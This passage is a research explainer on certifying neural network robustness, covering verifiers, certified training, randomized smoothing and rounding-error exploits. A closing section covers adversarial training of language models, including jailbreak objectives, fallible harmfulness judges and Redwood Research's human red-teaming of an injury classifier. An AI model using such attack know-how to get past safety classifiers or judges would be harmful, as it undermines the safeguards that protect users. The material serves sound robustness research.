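Semidefinite relaxations are tighter because they also track products of pairs of units. According to an explainer by the German institute appliedAI, standard solvers for them need time proportional to n⁶ and memory proportional to n⁴ for n units, so doubling the number of units multiplies the time by 64. Later solvers are efficient enough to handle networks with about 20,000 units. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) combines semidefinite bounds with CROWN. On some benchmark networks,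 the combination did better than strong verifiers that also use the exhaustive method described next.

### Branch-and-bound

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can use branch-and-bound, which divides the problem into parts and computes a new bound for each. If every part is safe, so is the whole perturbation set. If some part contains an adversarial example, the verifier has disproved robustness. Otherwise it divides the undecided parts again. A verifier is called complete if it would always reach the right answer given enough time.

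Splitting the input range at x = 0 solves the example on which both IBP and CROWN failed. For x ≥ 0, both ReLUs equal x and cancel, so the output is 0.5. For x ≤ 0, both are zero, so the output is again 0.5.

An image has too many pixels for this to work well, so verifiers usually split on an unstable ReLU instead, treating positive and negative inputs to that ReLU as separate cases. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that such a split may not tighten the bounds by itself, because bound propagation handles each unit separately. If we assume that the first ReLU in the example is active, the lower bound on the output becomes x/2, which is still −0.5 at x = −1. But x = −1 contradicts the assumption, and excluding negative x raises the bound to 0. Splitting on the second ReLU as well raises it to 0.5 in every case.

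Older verifiers included such constraints by solving a linear program for every part. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) built the constraints into bound propagation, using an adjustable multiplier for each split. A GPU can then process many parts at once, and the method was up to a thousand times faster than verifiers based on linear programs.

The worst-case running time is still exponential, as the hardness results for exact search imply. With 50 unstable ReLUs there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of active and inactive units. Good bounds usually rule out most of them early. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 60,000 tasks on image classifiers that had been trained to be easy to verify. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each task and left 2,994 undecided. Running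 just those undecided tasks one after another would take almost 35 days. On the hardest network, 14.33% of tasks timed out.

The size of the network is only part of the difficulty. The competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the tasks for that classifier allowed only a single pixel to change. The two vision transformers had just two and three layers, and each pixel could change by at most 1/255.

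### Training a network to be certifiable

Networks produced by ordinary adversarial training are very hard to verify. Melis and colleagues tried to certify several of them, allowing 1,000 seconds per image, and could not verify any of the first ten images on any network. Certified training therefore includes the bound in the training objective, so that the network learns weights for which a proof is feasible.

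Gowal and colleagues used IBP for this. For each training image, they took the lowest score that the intervals allow for the correct class and the highest score they allow for every other class, and computed the cross-entropy from these scores, which is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If this bound is below ln 2, the prediction for that image is certified. In the two-ReLU example with ε = 0.15, the lower bound of −0.1 on the margin gives a logistic loss of 0.744, while the true worst-case loss is 0.598.

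Starting with the full interval loss made training unstable, so Gowal and colleagues began with ordinary training and ε = 0, then slowly raised ε and the weight of the interval loss. They found that the network adapts until the loose bound becomes fairly tight. This is possible because interval bounds are exact when every path from a given input to the margin pushes the margin in the same direction. A single corner of the box is then the worst point for all the units at once, so treating them as independent does not loosen the bound.

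### Why looser bounds often train better

One would expect a tighter bound to give better results in training too. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found the opposite. They first measured how tight several bounds are on an ordinary MNIST network, where a higher number means that the method certifies more. Then they trained the same kind of network with each bound at ε = 0.3:

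| Bound used in training | Tightness on an ordinary network | Test images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals for unstable ReLUs only) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (CROWN for the last layer only) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (parallel upper and lower lines) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The problem must be in the optimization. hBox is provably tighter than IBP, so for any given weights it certifies every image that IBP certifies. The best possible weights for hBox are therefore at least as good as the best for IBP, but gradient descent does not find them.

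Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties that make a bound hard to train with. The first is discontinuity. Suppose the input z to a ReLU ranges from −1 to u. CROWN uses 0 as its lower bound on the output if u is at most 1, and z if u is greater. When a small change in the weights moves u from 0.999 to 1.001, the lowest value of this bound over the input range drops from 0 to −1. The gradient just before the jump does not reflect it. CROWN, CROWN-IBP and hBox all have such jumps.

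The second property is sensitivity. With some bounds, the loss is a complicated function of the weights even over short distances, so a gradient step can affect the loss quite differently from what the gradient predicts. IBP is continuous and not very sensitive. Jovanović and colleagues found support for this explanation in experiments on several datasets and networks, but they could not easily turn it into a better method, because fixing one property of a bound often made another worse.

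### Mixing an attack with interval bounds

Training on interval bounds alone gives strong certificates but reduces accuracy on unchanged images considerably. Newer methods therefore combine the interval bound with an attack. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes a family of such losses with an adjustable number α. The loss equals the attack loss at α = 0 and the interval loss at α = 1, and rises continuously in between. Two members of the family differ in what they average:

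- MTL-IBP averages the two losses: (1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss.
- CC-IBP averages the margins at the attacked input and their interval lower bounds, and then computes one loss from the result.

A related method, SABR, first runs PGD and then computes intervals over a small box around the point PGD finds. The box lies inside the perturbation set, and its intervals are much tighter than those for the whole set.

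Two methods from 2026 add distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Both use an adversarially trained teacher that is accurate but practically impossible to certify. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the student's internal features to resemble the teacher's, using both attacked inputs and interval bounds. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unchanged image, and adds the interval loss as a separate term. In a comparison with the same teachers and verifier, AD-CERT had higher certified accuracy and CC-Dist was more accurate on unchanged images.

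The interval term can have a very small weight. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Melis and colleagues varied α from 0.05 to 0.0005. Reducing α made the network more accurate on both unchanged and attacked images. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but collapsed when α fell below a certain point.

This trade-off makes it easy to overstate progress, because a new method can look better just by being tuned for a different compromise. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned each method over the whole range of compromises and found that recent advances were much smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially for larger perturbations. No method was best everywhere. SABR generally did better when accuracy on unchanged images mattered most, and MTL-IBP when certificates mattered most.

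A low mixed loss does not prove that the worst-case loss is low. If an image has an attack loss of 0.2 and an interval loss of 5, the MTL-IBP loss with α = 0.01 is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.248. This is well below ln 2, but the worst-case loss could be anywhere between 0.2 and 5. SABR's bound is valid only for the small box, not for the rest of the perturbation set.

After training, a verifier such as α,β-CROWN tries to certify each test image with the network's weights fixed. A proof is valid regardless of how the network was trained. If the verifier runs out of time, the image counts as uncertified, so certified accuracy also depends on how much computation is allowed.

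### Randomized smoothing

A different method avoids analyzing the network altogether. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how robust this majority vote is. Their noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every pixel. If the network gives the leading class with probability p > ½, then no change with a Euclidean length below

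R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. (The full theorem also uses the probability of the runner-up class and can give a larger radius.)

The proof asks which network would be the easiest to fool, given only that it returns the leading class with probability p. The answer is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's change δ. Adding δ moves the cloud of noisy copies straight toward that boundary, and the probability of the leading class falls to

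Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, a change of length 0.2 reduces the leading class's probability to 68%, so the prediction stays the same. A change of length 0.32 reduces it to 50%, so 0.32 is the certified radius. For any other network with the same p, the probability after the same change is at least as high.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use a small sample of noisy copies to guess the leading class, then a larger one to find a lower bound on p that holds with confidence 1 − α. (This α is unrelated to the α in certified training.) With σ = 0.25, 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, if all the copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.99931 and the radius is 0.25 × 3.2 = 0.80. This is the largest radius the test can certify with these settings, even for a network that gives the same answer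 to every input. If 9,900 copies agree, the radius is about 0.55. Ten times as many copies would raise the maximum only to 0.95.

A certificate of this kind can be wrong. With α = 0.001, each run has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large, so 10,000 runs could produce up to ten such errors on average. Certificates from interval bounds or branch-and-bound do not have this chance of error.

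The certificate also applies only to the smoothed model's vote. A tiny change may still fool the original network, so a defender has to use the smoothed model, which runs the network many times per input. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the model abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also force abstentions inside the certified radius by making the vote nearly even, since the theorem rules out only a different winner.

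Training on noisy images gave little protection in an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues also train on noisy images, but only so that the network classifies the noisy copies well. Their guarantee comes from the vote over those copies at prediction time.

Smoothing is attractive mainly because its theorem assumes nothing about the network, so it works for models of any size. But its natural perturbation set is an ℓ2 ball, and Cohen and colleagues prove that p alone cannot certify any larger set containing that ball. For CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.80 covers an ℓ∞ box with a half-width of only 0.80/√3072 ≈ 0.014, or about 3.7/255. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, the half-width is about 0.5/255, which is less than the smallest step of an 8-bit image.

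Other ℓ2 certificates do not use noise. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) classify a pretrained network's features with a simple statistical model whose safe radius has an explicit formula. That radius applies to the features, so to get one for images they also need a limit on how fast the features can change with the image.

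### What a certificate does not cover

If the perturbation set contains only small changes to each pixel, a certificate doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign or a new photograph of the same object. Each certificate also applies to only one input. High certified accuracy on test images describes how the model usually performs, but a new input needs its own certificate. A verifier that may take 1,000 seconds is too slow to provide one in a moving car.

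A certified prediction may also be wrong. A network that mistakes a truck for a car can have a valid certificate that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Certified accuracy excludes such cases, but measuring it requires labels, which aren't available when the model is in use. A certificate can even guarantee the wrong behavior, as it did for the edited MNIST digits described earlier.

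Some requirements are easy to write down. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of the aircraft, and engineers have stated ten properties that the advice should satisfy. But for images, no known formula describes every picture that looks the same to a person, so researchers have to prove something simpler.

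The competition also shows how far these substitutes can be from the real requirement. A benchmark on camera movement covers shifts of about a hundredth of a millimeter and rotations of 0.00025 degrees. Another tests distorted digits, but its perturbation set contains only the distortions that one generative model can produce. In a benchmark on text, a program writes variants of a sentence and converts each one into a list of 30 numbers. The perturbation set is the smallest box that contains all these lists. A rewording that the program did not write may be outside the box, and most points in the box may not correspond to any sentence.

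### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that an attacker can use the rounding errors to break a verifier's guarantee. Its attack started from artificially constructed inputs, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images.

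Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how rounding affects a type of certificate that can be checked in milliseconds. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much a margin can change per unit of distance, so a prediction is safe against ℓ2 changes of size ε if each margin is greater than its L times ε. Murray tested a certifier that does this check in exact arithmetic, using formally verified code. It still issued false certificates, because the network itself runs with rounding.

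For normally trained networks, these failures had no practical importance. Murray found them only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii, a search found no image that contradicted any test image's certificate.

The result was different when an attacker could tamper with the weights. Murray added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and canceled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding errors become large compared with the network's real signal. Accuracy on test images fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within ε that the network classified differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced at least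 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

Murray corrects for rounding by calculating how far it can move the scores anywhere in the perturbation set and requiring a margin large enough to cover that as well. This eliminated few certificates on most of the networks tested. It eliminated more on CIFAR-10, but extra measurements before deployment restored most of them.

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. The 2026 competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, but the organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. A false proof is exposed if another verifier produces a valid adversarial example, but otherwise it may go unnoticed. Two benchmarks address this. One contains logic problems with known answers, and the other contains networks with deliberately hidden adversarial examples that PGD has difficulty finding.

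Rounding makes even this check harder. Earlier competitions accepted adversarial examples that slightly exceeded the input limits, so a proof and a supposed counterexample could both count as correct. Since 2026, the changed input must satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output meets the failure condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the example still earns points but does not count as evidence against another verifier's proof.

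## How far apart tested and proved robustness are

A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Suppose a network classifies 70% of 10,000 test images correctly under every attack tried, and a verifier certifies 40%. Then 4,000 images are proved robust, 3,000 are failures (some even without an attack), and the other 3,000 are undecided. Each undecided image either is robust but the verifier couldn't prove it, or has an adversarial example that the attacks missed. The true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, and we can't infer from these two figures that it is near the middle.

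This works only if both numbers come from the same network, images and perturbation set. If the 70% comes from one network and the 40% from another, the 30-point difference also reflects the networks' sizes and training data, so it is not the share of undecided images.

### One network, both measurements

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for networks trained with certified training, all with the same seven-layer convolutional architecture. The AD-CERT figures come from Melis and colleagues. The other figures come from De Palma and are averages over several training runs. The last column shows the share of images whose status is unknown.

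| Training method | ε | Unchanged images | AutoAttack | Certified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31% |
| CC-Dist | 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.19% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.38% | 68.25% | 63.54% | 4.71% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 79.87% | 68.71% | 63.21% | 5.50% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85% |
| CC-Dist | 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 1.35% |
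| SABR | 8/255 | 52.34% | 36.03% | 35.16% | 0.87% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.22% | 36.09% | 35.06% | 1.03% |

At 8/255, the unknown share is about one percentage point, so we know the robustness of these networks almost exactly. Their robustness is poor, and they also misclassify nearly half of the unchanged images. At 2/255, the networks are much more robust and the unknown share is larger.

Even a few points of uncertainty can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. When Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT and CC-Dist at 2/255 using the same teacher and verifier, CC-Dist had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (69.97% against 68.38%), but AD-CERT had higher certified accuracy (65.20% against 59.80%). Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified and AutoAttack figures. AD-CERT's range falls entirely inside CC-Dist's, so either network could be the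 more robust one.

For adversarially trained networks, the interval is too wide to be very informative. De Palma tested the teachers used for CC-Dist, which have the same seven-layer architecture, and gave the verifier up to 600 seconds per image. The teacher for 2/255 classified 88.23% of unchanged images correctly and 73.26% under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified only six of the first 500 test images, or 1.2%. The teacher for 8/255 classified 78.16% and 41.62% correctly, and the verifier certified none of the 500.

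A smaller perturbation set makes proofs easier. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, De Palma's teacher had 34.17% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified 17.4% of the first 500 images. Melis and colleagues certified none of the first ten images for their own teachers and put certified accuracy at about zero on TinyImageNet too, but ten images are too few to support that estimate. If the true share were 17.4%, verification would still fail on all ten about 15% of the time.

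Figures for 500 images are also not directly comparable with those for a full test set. De Palma's TinyImageNet student has a certified accuracy of 32.6% on the first 500 images and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 32.30% on the full test set. Certified accuracy could not exceed accuracy under AutoAttack if both were measured on the same images.

### The most robust network of each kind

The public ranking RobustBench focuses on robustness under attack but also accepts models with certificates. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench's rankings, including 98 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The most robust of these 98 correctly classified 93.6% of unchanged images and 75.28% under AutoAttack.

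That model is a 94-layer network modified after training with MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's features. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the underlying network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and it reached 73.71% without MeanSparse. They list 316 million parameters for an 82-layer version, which suggests about 365 million for the 94-layer one. Its training data included 300 million different images from an image generator, compared with the 50,000 real training images in CIFAR-10.

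The record has barely moved since. The newest of Bunzel's 98 models dates from 2024, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey from October, still lists the network of Bartoldson and colleagues as the state of the art. A November paper, *DIGN* (2026), reports 76.11% under AutoAttack for a defense that uses noise. The defense uses a type of network with only about 6 million parameters, and a network of the same width reached 46.98% with a standard form of adversarial training. A 29-point jump calls for caution because noise can also mask gradients. Until an attack designed for this defense has failed, 76.11% is best treated as a loose upper bound on its robust accuracy.

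SortNet achieved the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, 40.39%, in the comparison by Melis and colleagues. It has a special architecture whose outputs can never change by more than its input does, and it classified 54.84% of unchanged images correctly. The best result for an ordinary ReLU network was 35.84%, from AD-CERT, which used seven layers and only the CIFAR-10 training images. De Palma notes that networks like SortNet improve with generated images, so 40.39% is not necessarily the limit for certified methods.

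The best accuracy under attack is thus about 35 percentage points above the best certified accuracy. Most of this difference comes from network size, data and training method rather than from the need for a proof. The seven-layer adversarially trained teacher had 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, only 1.2 points above SortNet's certified accuracy but 33.7 points below the top of RobustBench. Neither the teacher nor the top RobustBench network has useful certificates, so the need for a proof does not explain the 33.7-point difference between them.

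At ε = 2/255, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy, 65.08%, while SortNet reaches 56.94%. RobustBench has no ranking for this ε, so the best available comparison is with De Palma's seven-layer teacher, which reached 73.26% under AutoAttack.

### Loose verifiers

Loose bounds and time limits probably explain much of the unknown share for adversarially trained networks. At 8/255, replacing the teacher with a certifiably trained student lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by about 5 points but shrinks the unknown share from roughly 40 points to about 1. Years of attacks on adversarially trained networks have also lowered their accuracy by only a few points. Neither fact proves that any particular undecided image is robust.

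CC-Dist gives a second piece of evidence. De Palma reported a certified accuracy of 64.43% at 2/255, but Melis and colleagues got 59.80% when they trained and verified it with their own tools and teacher. Accuracy under AutoAttack hardly differed, at 70.62% and 69.97%. Melis and colleagues think the different teacher is the main remaining cause of the difference in certified accuracy.

Better verifiers could raise the lower bound for an existing network, but they could raise it very little for certifiably trained networks at 8/255. Even a perfect verifier could not certify more than 36.69% of images for AD-CERT, because AutoAttack has already found failures on the rest.

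### The cost of training for proofs

Certified training also changes the network itself, often making it less accurate on unchanged images. Any errors it adds on these images lower the maximum possible certified accuracy. In De Palma's comparison at 8/255, the student's accuracy on unchanged images was 23 points below the teacher's (55.13% against 78.16%). At 2/255 the gap was 6.7 points.

This comes on top of the cost of adversarial training. Bunzel compared the models on RobustBench with ordinary models, using unchanged images only:

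| Ranking | Models | Average loss against the best ordinary model | Average loss against a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, but it is approximate because Bunzel found published results for the same architecture for only 90 models and used a related architecture for most of the others. For CIFAR-100, accuracy falls by an average of 14.0 points if we count only exact matches. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary one.

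Certified training can make a network less robust than adversarial training would. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) compared the two on three image datasets in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*. Under AutoAttack, the best of four certified methods had an error up to 15 percentage points higher than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and up to 20 points higher on TinyImageNet. These results alone do not establish which networks are more robust, because AutoAttack may have missed more adversarial examples on the adversarially trained ones.

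De Bartolomeis and colleagues therefore also used a perturbation set for which they could measure the robust error exactly. They picked random directions at right angles to each other and let the attacker move an input up to ε either way along any one of them. The set is then a few line segments, so searching along each one finds any adversarial example.

In an artificial task with 10-dimensional data, each class lies on one of two concentric spheres. Training with COAP, a certified method, gave a robust error up to 45 percentage points higher than adversarial training did, and an ordinary error up to 25 points higher. On CIFAR-10, the robust error was up to 5 points higher and the ordinary error up to 15. In these tests, the adversarially trained network was more robust, although it had no certificate.

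They attribute the difference to unstable ReLUs, where the bounds are loosest. The gap grew in three situations:

- when ε was larger
- when the two classes were closer together
- when the allowed directions lined up better with the shortest path to the decision boundary

A tighter bound can sometimes help, which limits the earlier finding that looser bounds train better. For ℓ2 changes and for small ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10, COAP had the tightest bounds of the four methods and did best.

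All four methods are older than the mixed losses now in use, and the newer methods lose less accuracy under attack. De Palma's student networks were 2.6 points below their teachers under AutoAttack at 2/255 and 4.8 points below at 8/255. On MNIST, the student can be more robust than its teacher. At ε = 0.3, the AD-CERT student of Melis and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 93.98%, while its teacher had 93.83% accuracy under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy is an upper bound, so these figures prove that the student is more robust on those test images. De Bartolomeis and colleagues also found MNIST with ℓ∞ changes to be the exception.

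Some of the loss in accuracy in older comparisons was due to poor tuning. Kaulen and colleagues jointly tuned settings such as the learning rate, attack strength and the weight of the interval loss. For most methods, this improved on published results in both ordinary and certified accuracy.

### Size and training data

Certified networks might catch up if they were as large as the top models on RobustBench and trained on as many images. The evidence so far suggests that they would improve, but not that they would close the gap.

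*LipNeXt* (2026) scales certified networks to billions of parameters, so they no longer have to be small. When trained without generated images, it has the best results in its comparison on every measure except the largest radius on CIFAR-10, where a 2022 network with 136 million parameters certifies more images (49.0%). But these certificates are for ℓ2 changes of 36/255 to 108/255. The largest ℓ∞ boxes that fit inside those ℓ2 balls have half-widths of only about 0.65/255 to 1.95/255, so the results provide little evidence about robustness to ℓ∞ changes of 8/255.

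More data helps certified networks too. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, generated images have added up to 8 percentage points of certified accuracy in some cases. The survey also cites Prach and Lampert, who measured a gain of about 5 points on CIFAR-10 for each doubling of the training set. If that continued, gaining 35 points would take seven doublings, or 128 times as much data. According to the survey, the trend probably can't continue indefinitely.

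Scaling has limits for adversarial training too. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on data of varying amount and quality and fitted formulas to the results. With a better balance between size and data, a network with 79 million parameters beat an earlier record holder with 267 million by about one point, using the same training computation. But their formulas predict that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed.

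Part of the remaining 10% may come from attacked images that no longer clearly show the labeled object. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 reviewed the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that the best network got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labeled object, including some that clearly showed a different one. Without these images, the network's accuracy under attack rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study was small and had no independent human judges, but it suggests that 100% is the wrong target for both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy at ε = 8/255.

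### Attacks nobody has found yet

Stronger attacks could also lower the upper bound, but not below the certified accuracy. At 8/255, a new attack could succeed on at most 85 more of the 10,000 test images for the AD-CERT network. For the MNIST network trained at ε = 0.1, the limit is two images, because AutoAttack gives 98.55% and the certificates give 98.53%. AutoAttack's estimates are therefore close to exact on these networks.

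We can't assume that attacks measure robustness as accurately on adversarially trained networks as on networks with certified training, because certified training makes a network easier to analyze and may also make adversarial examples easier to find. For adversarially trained networks, the evidence is that different attacks agree. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a fast training method on CIFAR-10. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are based on PGD, and the other two found no failures that those had missed. This makes masked gradients less likely, but all four attacks could still miss the same adversarial examples.

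A large undiscovered weakness in the leading adversarially trained networks seems unlikely after so many attempts to break them, but no proof rules it out. Verifiers certify almost nothing at 8/255 for a seven-layer network of this kind, so they are far from able to give a useful lower bound for one with 94 layers. The figure of 75.28% could fall by a fraction of a point or by much more, and existing certificates put no useful limit on the drop.

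## Language models: adversarial training without an agreed threat model

For image classifiers, attacks and certificates can be compared because both refer to the same perturbation set. Researchers have not agreed on such a set for language models that answer questions or carry out tasks. Developers still train these models adversarially, which often makes known attacks less successful. But measured attack success rates are weaker evidence about the worst case for these models than for image classifiers.

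### The objective with text in place of pixels

A language model reads a text, called the prompt, and writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A natural version of the minimax objective is

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of H(θ, x′) ]

Here x is a harmful request, S(x) is the set of prompts that an attacker may send instead, and H(θ, x′) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives a harmful response to x′. If the model works as an agent, x′ also includes what it encounters, such as emails and the results of its own actions.

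Attacks on images need a limit because a large enough change to the image, such as replacing a cat with a dog, also changes the right answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this reason does not apply to harmful text, which a model should never produce, whatever the prompt. Researchers therefore almost always let the attacker use any prompt.

Without a limit on how an attacker can change the prompt x, the inner maximum is the same for every x, so averaging over x has no effect and the objective depends on a single worst prompt. That prompt can be trivial, such as an instruction to repeat harmful text included in the prompt. Rando and colleagues see no clear standard for which prompts should count. A model that refuses every request would also minimize the objective, so training needs a second term that rewards usefulness.

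Adversarial training for language models also lacks a ground-truth label. Another language model usually judges whether a response is harmful, and it can be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested such judges on responses to attacks. One of them, JailJudge, scored between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

A search for the worst case also tends to find the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, an attack that tries 100 prompts has a 63% chance of getting at least one response flagged even if all are harmless. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a manual check suggested that in some cases most of the successes reported by the automatic judge were false alarms. A judge can also miss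 harmful responses. For images, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, but a fallible judge can make measured robustness either too high or too low.

Finding the exact maximum is infeasible in practice. An attacker who may add 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10^90 options, and gradient steps cannot move smoothly from one token to another. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) notes that standard attacks generally break undefended image classifiers completely, while automatic attacks on undefended language models typically succeeded much less than 100% of the time. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that attack success rises predictably with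 the computation spent, but that larger models are not consistently more robust.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), an early experiment from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, used people as both attackers and judges. The task was deliberately simple. A language model must add one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt without injuring any character. A second model, the classifier, scores each continuation for injury, and the system rejects any that score above a threshold. An injurious continuation that gets through counts as a catastrophe.

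They trained the classifier on 166,210 labeled passages and then collected adversarial examples in three rounds, retraining after each:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored below 5%. This added 1,492 passages to the training set.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, which added 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. This added 4,904.

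Each time, Ziegler and colleagues removed the same number of ordinary passages, so that any improvement came from the kind of data and not the amount. They then measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find one new adversarial example:

| Attack | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

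Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure. This is useful, but it does not limit how many failures exist, and an attacker with twice as much time would find about as many as before.

Adversarial training had almost no room to improve the classifier on ordinary story continuations. In a random sample of 100,033 passages, the original classifier missed two of the 2,447 injurious ones, and the retrained classifiers missed two or three. These counts are too small to rank the classifiers, and two misses are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.3%. Misses were rare largely because the threshold was strict. The system rejected any passage with a score above about 0.2%, including roughly a quarter of the harmless ones, yet people liked the accepted continuations about as much as unfiltered ones.

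The failures that contractors found in the final classifier were somewhat milder than those in earlier ones, according to a researcher who rated ten failures per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst of the ten from the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, with different strategies, they found passages describing direct injuries that the classifier accepted. How severe the remaining failures seemed therefore depended on who searched for them. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of these weaknesses had probably been there from the start.

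### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Human attackers are slow, and automatic searches over text take a lot of computation. R2D2 (Mazeika et al., 2024) searches for text attacks during training and needs 2,570 passes through the model for each adversarial example. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) reduced this to 20 by perturbing the input's embeddings within a ball instead of searching over text.

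A language model first converts each token into a vector called its embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues let the attacker move every embedding in the prompt by a distance of at most ε, and searched for the worst move with ten gradient steps. Their training took at least 299 times less computation than training with R2D2.

The attacker and the defender have different objectives in this method. The training data pair each harmful request with a harmful response and a refusal. The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful response most likely. Training then makes that response less likely and the refusal more likely.

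A low probability for one harmful response guarantees little, because the model could give a reworded version instead. Even if a model gives every token of a 100-token response a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of only 0.00003. By contrast, if the refusal has a probability of at least 99% everywhere in the ball, all harmful responses together have a probability of at most 1%. But the attack does not minimize the refusal's probability, so it does not test this condition directly.

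The ball also has only a loose connection to real text, since almost all the points inside it correspond to no text. Xhonneux and colleagues set its radius ε to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average length of an embedding. If two words have embeddings of average length at right angles to each other, they are 1.41 lengths apart, or 14 to 28 times the radius. A ball around one word would not contain the other, so even a proof for the whole ball would not cover swapping one for the other.

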